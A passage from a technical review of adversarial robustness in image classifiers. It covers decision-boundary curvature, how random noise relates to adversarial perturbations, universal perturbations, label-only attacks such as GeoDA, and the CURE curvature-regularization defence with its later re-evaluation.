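Under an ℓ∞ limit, if every pixel changes by a random amount between −a and a, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by a‖w‖₂/√3. An adversary with the same limit moves every pixel in the most harmful direction and changes the score by a‖w‖₁. Up to a constant factor, the ratio of these changes is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is √d if all weights have the same size and about 0.80√d if the weights point in a random direction. It is 1 if the classifier depends on a single pixel, because there are no other contributions to cancel. In ℓ1, where the noise is sparse, the corresponding factor is √(2d ln d), which is about 1,900 for a 224 × 224 image.

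For curved boundaries, Franceschi and colleagues replaced the inscribed balls with a condition they call locally approximately flat. The condition uses the tangent plane at the nearest boundary point and two planes parallel to it, one at a distance of γΔ on each side. Within a radius η of the image, every point on the image's side of the nearer parallel plane must keep the original label, and every point beyond the farther one must have a different label. The bounds then change only by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ. The radius η has to be at least as large as the noise, so the condition covers a larger region than "locally" suggests. But it allows creases in the boundary, and Franceschi and colleagues note that the results hold even if the condition is true only with high probability, so it is closer than the inscribed ball to what random noise requires.

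The estimate is based on the random-direction formula, with one constant fitted by experiment. A linear classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 gave a constant of 0.72 at ε = 1.5%. With the same constant, the estimate also predicted the robustness of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images for every norm tested. The minimal perturbations for VGG-19 came from DeepFool, so an error in DeepFool's distances would directly affect the prediction.

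The theory also predicts how coarsely one can round an image's pixel values without changing its label. With the fitted constant, the largest safe step between levels is about 315 times the minimal ℓ∞ perturbation for a 224 × 224 image. If that perturbation is 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 255, the step is about 31 and the image needs eight levels, or three bits per value. The prediction was a good approximation in a test on 8,000 ImageNet images, most of which kept their label with as few as three bits.

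For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, the factor is ‖w‖₂/‖√Σw‖₂. This is √d if the noise is equally strong in all pixels. Franceschi and colleagues also tested 30,000 images with noise that affects only nearly white pixels. With ε = 15%, the theory predicts a ratio between ½√d and 2√d, assuming that the gradient has no special relation to the noisy pixels. The measured ratios mostly stayed in this range but exceeded it for images with many white pixels. They attribute this to the assumption failing because white pixels often belong to the background.

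### From error rates to adversarial distance

For Gaussian noise and a flat boundary, constants and bounds are unnecessary. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel, its component towards the boundary is a normal variable with the same standard deviation. The label changes when this component exceeds Δ, so the error rate μ determines the distance:

Δ = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this formula to argue that adversarial examples aren't surprisingly close. For example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10 the noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54, about 24 times as long.

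They tested the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each image they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that projected gradient descent could find. Most images came close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and the perturbations found for it were larger than the formula predicts.

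The agreement is only approximate for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the attack found an error at a distance of 0.159, while the formula predicted 0.081. (That prediction corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, but the printed rate is 0.21%, which would give 0.115.) For an ImageNet picture of a panda, the attack found an image classified as a poodle at 0.189, while the formula predicted 0.246. But an attack that could choose any class changed the classification from panda to indri at a distance of only 0.024.

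Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the boundary. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Equality holds when the errors lie behind a flat boundary, so a flat boundary gives the largest median distance possible for a given error rate in noise. The networks they tested were close to this limit.

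However, the theorem covers the distance to an error from typical noisy images, not from the original image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is correct everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 nearly always has a length between 5.3 and 5.8, and it exceeds 5.71, causing an error, about 1% of the time. A typical noisy image is only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the original image is 5.71 away, 25 times as far as the flat formula predicts, because the boundary is a sphere centered on it. Without some limit on curvature, errors in noise don't imply a small adversarial perturbation of the clean image.

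Ford and colleagues found a milder exception in practice. Adversarial training on MNIST made a network more robust to small perturbations without improving its accuracy in noise. They attribute this to a decision boundary that isn't close to linear.

### Whether noise can reveal or cure the weakness

If the two kinds of robustness are linked, random noise might be a cheap way to find adversarial weaknesses. For a flat boundary, it isn't. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius sΔ changes the label with a probability of at most

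½(1 − 1/s²)^(d/2).

For CIFAR-10 and s = 10, this is about one in ten million.

They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, attacked each image, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the adversarial one. In the median case, at least one of them changed the label for 41% of the vulnerable test images, although the formula allows at most 0.02%. With noise up to five times as long, the share was 2.6%. The boundary may bend towards the images, but an imprecise attack would be enough to explain the result. If the adversarial perturbations were twice as long as the true minimum, the noise would be 20Δ long and would change nearly every image's label at least once in 2,000 attempts, even with a flat boundary. On ImageNet, where images have far more dimensions, noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation changed the label for only 1.4% of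 images on VGG-19 and 2.5% on ResNet-50.

Training on noisy images has given mixed results. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately increased the distance to the boundary, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found no significant reduction in vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task on which they could approximate training with unlimited data. Ordinary test errors on this task were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting perturbations to realistic images reduced adversarial errors by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and the remaining errors were again close to the true boundary. This fits the link between adversarial examples and errors in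 noise, but it also shows that low error on clean images isn't enough to prevent adversarial errors.

Random noise is useful for testing defences because it needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't distort the results. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to rely on gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a defence greatly increases the distances that DeepFool reports but leaves the error rate in noise unchanged, either the model's decision boundary has become much more curved or the reported distances are wrong.

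## What measurements of real decision boundaries found

The link between random and adversarial noise depends on decision boundaries having little curvature. To check whether trained networks have such boundaries, researchers have computed curvature from second derivatives at boundary points and built attacks that succeed only if the boundary has a particular shape.

### From second derivatives to curvature

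Let f be the logit of the image's class minus the logit of a rival class, so that f is positive on the image's side, and let z be a point on the boundary. Moving a small distance t from z along a unit vector u in the tangent plane changes f by about ½t²uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian of f at z. (There is no first-order term because u is perpendicular to the gradient.) To get back to the boundary, the point has to move about ½t²uᵀHu/‖∇f‖ at right angles to the tangent plane. A circle of radius R departs from its tangent by about t²/(2R), so the boundary's curvature in direction u is

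κ(u) = uᵀHu / ‖∇f‖.

Multiplying all logits by ten leaves κ unchanged. With this choice of f, κ is positive if the boundary bulges towards the image and negative if it curves around it. At the point on the ellipse nearest to (2, 1), u = (−0.80, 0.60), uᵀHu = 4.17 and ‖∇f‖ = 5.54, so κ = 0.75.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, H has about 23 billion entries. But the formula needs only the vector Hu, which is the rate at which the gradient changes along u. Two gradient computations a small distance h apart approximate it:

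Hu ≈ [∇f(z + hu) − ∇f(z)] / h.

Automatic differentiation can also compute Hu exactly by differentiating the scalar ∇f·u. Averaging κ(u) over random tangent directions then estimates the mean curvature. A program can find the most curved directions by repeatedly multiplying a vector by PHP, where P removes the component along the gradient.

Paiton and colleagues dispute the curvature formulas in earlier papers, which they tested on spheres of radius R, where every principal curvature should be 1/R. One version, which uses the gradient in P without scaling it to length 1, produced errors of up to 150,000. The properly scaled version, PHP/‖∇f‖, was also wrong, but its average error in d dimensions was 1/(dR) in every test. One extra zero among the d eigenvalues would produce this error, and the matrix does have such a zero, for the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The formula is therefore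 correct for tangent directions. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier studies may have computed the right curvatures for their own networks despite the printed formulas.

### Networks made of flat pieces

Most of the networks in these studies are piecewise linear because they use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. H is then zero almost everywhere, so the exact formula gives no curvature. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) instead describes how such a boundary bends by the angles between its adjacent flat pieces.

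A finite step h avoids this problem because the two gradients can come from different pieces, but the result depends on h. Suppose a boundary in the plane consists of straight pieces 0.01 long, and its direction turns by 0.005 radians at each crease. On a larger scale it looks like a circle of radius 2, with a curvature of 0.5. A step of 0.0001 would give a curvature of 0 at 99% of the boundary points and 50 at the other 1%. The average is 0.5, but the largest value changes with the step. For ReLU networks, averages over many points are therefore more reliable than extremes.

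According to Paiton and colleagues, DeepFool's inventors used finite differences in their curvature studies. Paiton and colleagues trained their own networks with ELU, a smooth activation function that makes the second derivatives well defined. This hardly changed the accuracy, but the measurements describe a slightly different network from the usual one.

### A few curved directions among thousands

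Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the first broad survey of trained networks in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018 as *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*. For two networks, LeNet and NIN, they located the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images and computed the principal curvatures there. Averaged over all images, the large majority of the curvatures were close to zero, and a few were clearly positive or negative.

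*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that the boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with the number of layers in networks with random weights, so depth alone doesn't keep a boundary flat. The boundary could still be flat in most directions, because this result concerns the most curved ones.

Fawzi and colleagues then examined whether the decision boundary curves most along the same directions near different images. They collected the most curved directions for 100 training images and extracted the ones these images had most in common. Near 1,000 unseen images, LeNet's boundary was also much more curved along these common directions than along random ones. Displayed as pictures, the leading directions are small, localized stripes.

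The directions in which the boundary curves were also the ones in which the classifier was vulnerable. For each change to the image, the table shows the fraction of its length that lies in the subspace spanned by the first 200 common directions.

| Change to the image | LeNet | NIN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

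The value for random noise matches the one expected by chance, √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.255. About 40% of the squared length of DeepFool's perturbation lies in a subspace with only 6.5% of the dimensions. LeNet also made far more errors when the noise was confined to this subspace than when it was perpendicular to it.

Local flatness doesn't determine the overall shape of a class's region, so Fawzi and colleagues studied that shape separately in CaffeNet. They tried to connect pairs of images with the same predicted label by a path that never leaves the region. If the straight line between two images left the region, they moved its midpoint back inside and repeated the procedure on each half. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, and also when the second endpoint was an adversarial image or perturbed noise that CaffeNet put in the same class. The regions therefore seem to be connected,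 although the method checks only sampled points along each path. The regions aren't convex, since a random mixture of two images from a region stayed inside only about 80% of the time, and mixtures of five or more usually fell outside.

### The asymmetry and a detector built on it

The positive and negative curvatures don't cancel, and their mean has the same sign near nearly all natural images. An adversarial image that has just crossed the boundary is on the other side of the same surface, so the sign reverses. Fawzi and colleagues used this to detect adversarial images. Their detector estimates the mean curvature with random vectors, averages it over the rival classes and compares the result with a threshold. To save time, it uses the derivatives at the image itself instead of searching for the nearest boundary point.

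On CIFAR-10, the sign of the mean curvature correctly identified 97% of natural images and 96% of DeepFool's images for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN. On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet with the best threshold. The class with the largest curvature also correctly estimated the original label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

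Which way the boundary bends on average is unclear, because the preprint describes the mean curvature near natural images as negative in its text but positive in its table of results. The order in which the formulas subtract the two logits also changes between sections. In related work on universal perturbations, the same researchers call a boundary positive if it curves around the image. If "negative" in the text follows that convention, the boundary bulges slightly towards natural images on average. Paiton and colleagues also found mostly negative mean curvature near natural images for standard networks. They note that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if its radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the image. That constraint applies only to a boundary that curves around the image, so "positive" has the same meaning in their work and their result supports the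 same reading.

The detector depends on the adversarial image being very close to the boundary, as DeepFool's images are. Its accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by 2 or 5. An attacker could easily do the same, so the researchers suggest combining the detector with others that work better on larger perturbations.

### One perturbation for many images

If images share vulnerable directions, a single perturbation might fool a network on most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had already built such perturbations out of DeepFool steps. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images:

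1. If adding v already changes the label of an image x, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + v to find the smallest additional change that crosses the boundary, and add it to v.
3. If v now exceeds the permitted size, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit.

The passes continue until v fools the network on a chosen share of the training images. The algorithm searches for a universal perturbation within the limit, not the smallest one.

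The ImageNet experiment used 10,000 training images, ten per class. The perturbation's size was limited to 2,000 in ℓ2, about 4% of an average image's length, or to 10 in ℓ∞ on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows the fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used.

| Network | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
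| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of validation images. Perturbations also transferred between networks. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of images, and fooling rates across all pairs of different networks ranged from 39% to 74%.

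Fine-tuning VGG-F on universal perturbations helped only a little. After five epochs, a newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. A second round of fine-tuning raised the rate to 80.0%. One reason may be that many different universal perturbations exist. Shuffling the training images produced five perturbations for GoogLeNet that were almost perpendicular to one another.

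### Why the same perturbation works on different images

Random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images, so the universal perturbation must exploit some similarity in the boundary near different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first examined the boundary's orientation by computing minimal perturbations, which are perpendicular to it, for many images. Most of these perturbations lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector of norm 2,000 from the 100 leading dimensions fooled the network on 38% of new images, so orientation explains part of the effect.

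*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a theorem for locally flat boundaries. Suppose each image is at distance 1 from its boundary and all the perpendiculars to the boundaries lie in an m-dimensional subspace. By the same argument as for random noise, a random vector in that subspace needs a length of only around √m to reach the boundary for many images, but it points away from the boundary for about half of them. With a flat boundary between two equally common classes, a single vector can fool the classifier on at most half of the images. Flatness alone therefore can't explain fooling rates of 80% or 90%. The subspace found for deep networks is also too large to guarantee small perturbations.

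Curvature removes the problem with the sign. Suppose that, in some plane through the image, the boundary curves around the image and lies inside a circle of radius R that touches it at the nearest point, a distance Δ away. If the image moves parallel to the tangent, it leaves the circle, and so changes its label, after a distance of at most

√(R² − (R − Δ)²) = √(2RΔ − Δ²).

This is true in both directions, so v and −v both work. When R = 50Δ, the distance is about 10Δ. If the boundary were flat, the image could move parallel to it forever without crossing.

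The theorem assumes that the boundary curves around nearly all images in this way, along most directions of a common subspace with m dimensions. With Δ = 1, there is then a vector of length at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

that changes the label of all but a share δ of the images, plus a further share for which a random direction in the subspace lacks the assumed curvature. As the paper writes the model, κ is 1/(2R). The second term is roughly the sideways distance derived above. The first allows for a random vector that also points partly away from the boundary. For R = 50, m = 100 and δ = 0.1 the guaranteed length is about 34, so the bound is looser than the simple geometry suggests. The circle also has to contain the boundary over the whole length of the perturbation, which second derivatives at a single point can't establish.

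The proof uses random vectors from the common subspace, so it can be tested by drawing such vectors for a real network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the Hessians at boundary points near 100 CIFAR-10 training images, projected them onto the tangent planes, averaged them, and kept the leading eigenvectors. When the resulting subspace had few dimensions, LeNet's boundary did curve around unseen images on average within it. They drew random vectors from this subspace with a fifth of the norm that ordinary random noise needs to fool the network on most images. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars fooled it clearly less often.

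On CIFAR-10, √d ≈ 55, so a fifth of the norm of random noise is about 11Δ. If curvature were the only cause, the circles would need a radius of about 60Δ. A boundary can curve this much in a few dozen directions even if its mean curvature is close to zero or has the opposite sign.

### The same directions carry the class information

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that networks also rely on the curved directions to classify ordinary images. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to the boundary with that class and averaged the Hessians of the logit difference there. The eigenvectors of the averaged Hessian gave curved and flat directions for the class. Moving an image far enough along the most positively curved direction, forwards or backwards, raised the score for the class until the network predicted it.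 Moving it along the most negatively curved direction had the opposite effect, and moving it along a flat direction changed almost nothing.

Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components in selected directions. In many cases, a few of the most curved directions per class recovered most of the network's accuracy, while the same number of flat directions did little to recover it. The perturbations from DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the universal algorithm lay largely in the same curved subspaces. When Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to a subspace, it found small perturbations only if the subspace contained directions useful for classification.

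This makes it hard to defend a network by discarding the vulnerable directions. Jetley and colleagues tested one such defence, which shrinks each image and enlarges it again before classification. They computed DeepFool perturbations for AlexNet without the defence, then applied them to 2,000 ImageNet images with the defence in place. The last three columns show the fooling rate for perturbations at one, five and ten times their original size.

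| Reduced width in pixels | Accuracy | Original size | × 5 | × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

The defence loses much of its protection against larger perturbations, though it appears to work against those of the original size. Even perturbations ten times larger are only about 2% of the image's norm. These perturbations weren't designed for the defended network, and DeepFool found smaller ones when Jetley and colleagues restricted it to the directions that survive the resizing.

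Their results complicate the claim that curvature causes the vulnerability. Among the directions they examined, those with strong curvature near the image also had a steep slope over a longer distance. When they replaced the curved directions with the main directions of a collection of DeepFool perturbations, which use only gradients, they saw the same pattern of accuracies. They also did not project their Hessians onto the tangent plane or divide them by the gradient's norm, so the Hessians reflect how strongly the logits respond as well as how much the boundary bends. The curved subspace's better fooling rate on LeNet is evidence that curvature also contributes, but it comes from one small network.

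### A test of flatness that uses only labels

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, designed an attack for someone who can submit images to a classifier but sees only the predicted label. Without gradients, the attacker has to infer the boundary's orientation from the labels. GeoDA repeats three operations:

1. Start from a boundary point z, which a binary search can find. Add Gaussian noise ηᵢ to it N times and record ρᵢ = 1 if the label differs from the original image's and ρᵢ = −1 if not.
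2. Compute the average of ρᵢηᵢ. This estimates the direction w perpendicular to the boundary.
3. For an ℓ2 attack, go back to the original image and search along the estimated direction for a new boundary point.

If the boundary is a plane, ρᵢ is the sign of w·ηᵢ. Averaging then cancels the components of the noise parallel to the plane and leaves the component along w. In effect, GeoDA makes SuperDeepFool's correction with an estimated perpendicular. Rahmati and colleagues prove that GeoDA converges to the minimal ℓ2 perturbation if the boundary's curvature is bounded.

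The estimate is noisy in high dimensions. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel, the average has a component of about 0.8σ along w and an error of about σ√(d/N) at right angles to it. With 1,000 queries on a 224 × 224 colour image, the estimate would be about 86 degrees from the true direction. GeoDA can therefore restrict the noise to a subspace of smooth, low-frequency patterns. In a subspace with 1,000 dimensions, the same number of queries would give an estimate about 51 degrees from the part of w that lies in the subspace.

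Rahmati and colleagues report that GeoDA finds smaller perturbations with fewer queries than the best existing attacks of this kind. This supports the assumption of flatness only in the sense that it suggests low mean curvature close to the boundary point. To a first approximation, curvature shifts the boundary by ½σ²(d − 1)κ̄ for typical noise, where κ̄ is the mean curvature, while the noise component along w is about σ. The method therefore works well if ½σ(d − 1)κ̄ is much smaller than 1. As with the √d rule for random noise, a few strongly curved directions would make little difference, so GeoDA's success is compatible with the curved subspace behind universal perturbations.

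### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

Paiton and colleagues looked for many short perturbations of the same image, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. On a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, they found 50 such perturbations for each of 100 test images. The boundary lay within an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 for 98% of the images in the first direction and 89% in the tenth.

A linear classifier with ten classes can't have ten mutually orthogonal minimal perturbations for one image. The perpendiculars to its nine boundaries span at most nine dimensions, so a tenth direction would be parallel to every boundary and never reach one. Imprecise perturbations could explain some additional directions, since each would leave part of a perpendicular unused. But the curvature measurements also suggest that the boundaries bend. Paiton and colleagues measured 500 boundary points, ten for each of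 50 images, and found both positive and negative principal curvatures at every point. The boundary was also more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images. The distance to it changed smoothly in directions between the 50 perturbations, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets.

These measurements also help address a weakness of the earlier ones, which mostly used networks designed in 2016 or before. ResNet-50 and a much wider residual network had similar curvature profiles, although the check on the wider network covered only ten images. The training method had a much larger effect than the architecture. But all the networks whose curvature these studies measured are convolutional, so the results may not apply to transformers.

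## CURE: training a network to have low curvature

Decision boundaries bend mainly in a few directions, and networks are especially vulnerable in those directions. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tested whether reducing curvature during training makes a network more robust. They worked with the curvature of the loss, which is easier to penalize than the curvature of the boundary. Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), made networks nearly as robust as adversarial training does, without training on adversarial examples.

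### The loss before and after adversarial training

The idea for CURE came from comparing normally trained ResNet-18 networks before and after fine-tuning on adversarial examples from DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and for 10 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

They measured loss curvature through the Hessian H of the loss ℓ with respect to the 3,072 pixel values. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along perpendicular directions, one for each pixel value. They computed products Hz from gradient differences over a finite step h, so that the measurement would include the abrupt changes in slope between the linear pieces of a ReLU network. On average over 100 test images, the original networks had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the large ones on both datasets.

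If the loss is nearly linear around an image, one gradient is enough to find a good perturbation, so simple attacks should do almost as well as complicated ones. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under four attacks that change each pixel by at most 4/255.

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
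| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, the fast gradient sign method failed on many images where PGD succeeded. On the fine-tuned network, the two attacks' success rates were about four percentage points apart, and DeepFool's was within one point of the strongest attack's.

### Curvature relative to slope

A Hessian can shrink simply because the loss has become less steep. Halving the loss everywhere halves both its gradient and its Hessian, but the function is no closer to linear. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore proposed normalized curvature,

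C = ‖H‖₂ / ‖∇ℓ‖₂,

where ‖H‖₂ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Over a perturbation of length s, the linearization error is at most about ½Cs times the largest change that the linearization predicts for that length.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later used this measure to compare a standard CIFAR-10 network with two adversarially trained ones. The last column is C times the median distance that SuperDeepFool found, taking that distance as 0.09 for the standard network.

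| Training | Mean Hessian norm | Mean C | C × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 600 | 74 | 6.7 |
| Adversarial, with DDN | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Adversarial, with SuperDeepFool | 0.73 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Adversarial training reduced the Hessian norm by factors of about 200 and 800, but normalized curvature only by factors of 17 and 45. The rest of the reduction came from smaller gradients. The boundary was also further away, so the loss was only two to four times closer to linear over the whole distance to it.

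Normalized curvature also seems to depend less on which images one measures. For a standard network on CIFAR-100, Srinivas and colleagues found gradient and Hessian norms more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while normalized curvature differed by only 2.5%.

### How curvature shortens the distance

Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the label changes. Let g be the norm of the gradient at the image and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, which must not be negative. If the loss is approximately quadratic, a perturbation of length s can raise it by at most gs + ½νs². Setting this equal to c and solving for s gives the shortest distance at which the label could change:

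s ≥ (√(g² + 2νc) − g) / ν.

As ν approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches c/g, the distance for a linear loss. With g = c = 1, it falls from 1 at ν = 0 to 0.73 at ν = 1 and 0.5 at ν = 4.

Moving along u, the eigenvector for ν, gives an upper bound with the same formula, except that |∇ℓ·u|, the slope along u, replaces g. The two bounds are equal if the gradient is parallel to u. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine between the gradient and u of 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. With g = c = 1 and ν = 4, a cosine of 0.43 would place the distance between 0.50 and 0.61.

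The quadratic approximation can fail badly for images that a network classifies with confidence. Consider a linear classifier with two classes, a weight norm of 10 and an image 0.5 from the boundary. The logits differ by 5, so the usual log loss is almost flat at the image, with g = 0.067 and ν = 0.66. The label changes when the loss reaches log 2, which requires a rise of c = 0.69. The formula gives a minimum distance of 1.34, nearly three times the true distance, because the loss curves much more strongly on the way to the boundary than at the image. The formula guarantees a minimum distance only if ν is at least as large as the curvature everywhere along the path. For this classifier, ν = 25 is large enough, and the guaranteed distance is 0.23.

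### The penalty

To make all eigenvalues small, one can penalize the sum of their squares. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z, but estimating it accurately takes many vectors for every image. Since only a few eigenvalues are large, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a single direction in which they expected high curvature:

z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖₂.

This is the direction of the fast gradient sign method, scaled to length 1. CURE then minimizes

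ℓ(x) + γ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where γ sets the weight of the penalty and absorbs the factor 1/h². Using the gradient itself as z gave almost identical results.

The step h sets the distance over which the loss should be close to linear. For CIFAR-10, it rose from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs of fine-tuning and stayed there for the remaining 15. h was probably measured with pixel values from 0 to 1, although the paper describes them as running from 0 to 255. A step of 1.5 would move each pixel value by about 1.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.027. On the 0 to 1 scale, that is about 7/255, close to the test budget of 8/255, but on the 0 to 255 scale it is far less than the 8 units allowed in the tests.

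Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method perturbs the image in the same direction as CURE, but it reduces the loss at the perturbed image instead of penalizing the change in the gradient. Training can lower that loss by making the loss function curve so that the gradient at the original image no longer points toward perturbations that raise the loss. Earlier work had found that such training didn't make networks robust against stronger attacks.

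Penalizing curvature in one direction could leave the loss curved in others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore tracked the sum of the Hessian's squared eigenvalues during fine-tuning, estimating it with 100 random vectors for each of 1,000 images. The sum fell as robust accuracy rose.

### What CURE costs

The penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack in adversarial training. CURE needs more computation than those two passes, because updating the weights also requires differentiating through the two gradients. When Srinivas and colleagues timed a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, an epoch took about 100 seconds with standard training and about 500 seconds with either CURE or adversarial training that used three attack steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) similarly estimates that methods that compute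 or penalize the input Hessian are often four times slower than standard training.

If every attack step adds the same time, ten steps would take about 1,400 seconds per epoch, nearly three times as long as CURE. CURE also needs only 20 epochs because it starts from a trained network. But adversarial training can start from a trained network too, as the DeepFool fine-tuning did.

### The original results

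Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested CURE with PGD in ℓ∞, using 20 steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 10 steps and a budget of 12/255 on SVHN. They took the figures for adversarial training from earlier papers. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images first, then under attack.

| Network | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
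| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 96.3% / 0.9% | 91.1% / 28.4% | 93% / 33% |

The CURE paper called the method's robustness "on par with adversarial training", although it was four to seven points lower. The paper suggested that adversarial training may have effects that second derivatives don't capture, or that better values of γ and h might close the gap.

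Because CURE acts on gradients, it could produce gradient masking instead of robustness. If it had, a longer gradient attack might have found many more adversarial examples. But PGD with 40 or 100 steps reduced the accuracy of the WRN-28-10 only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used SPSA, which estimates slopes by comparing the loss at randomly perturbed images and doesn't need the network's gradients. SPSA left accuracy at 44.5%, so it was weaker than PGD. On a sample of 1,000 images, the two attacks had similar effects on the logits in all but a few cases.

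### How much of the parity survived

Croce and Hein later obtained two CURE networks from the method's inventors and tested them with AutoAttack for *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. The table compares their accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with those of a well-known adversarially trained network.

| Network | Originally reported | Targeted PGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
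|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, WRN-28-10 | 41.4% | 38.5% | 39.0% | 47.7% | 38.5% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial training, WRN-34-10 | 47.0% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

CURE's figures fell by less than three points, about as much as adversarial training's did. In the same evaluation, eight of 49 defended models lost more than 30 points. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was nine to ten points weaker on the CURE networks than the best gradient attack. The original finding that CURE doesn't rely on gradient masking therefore held up. The two wide networks were still about 5.5 points apart, though their different depths may explain some of the gap.

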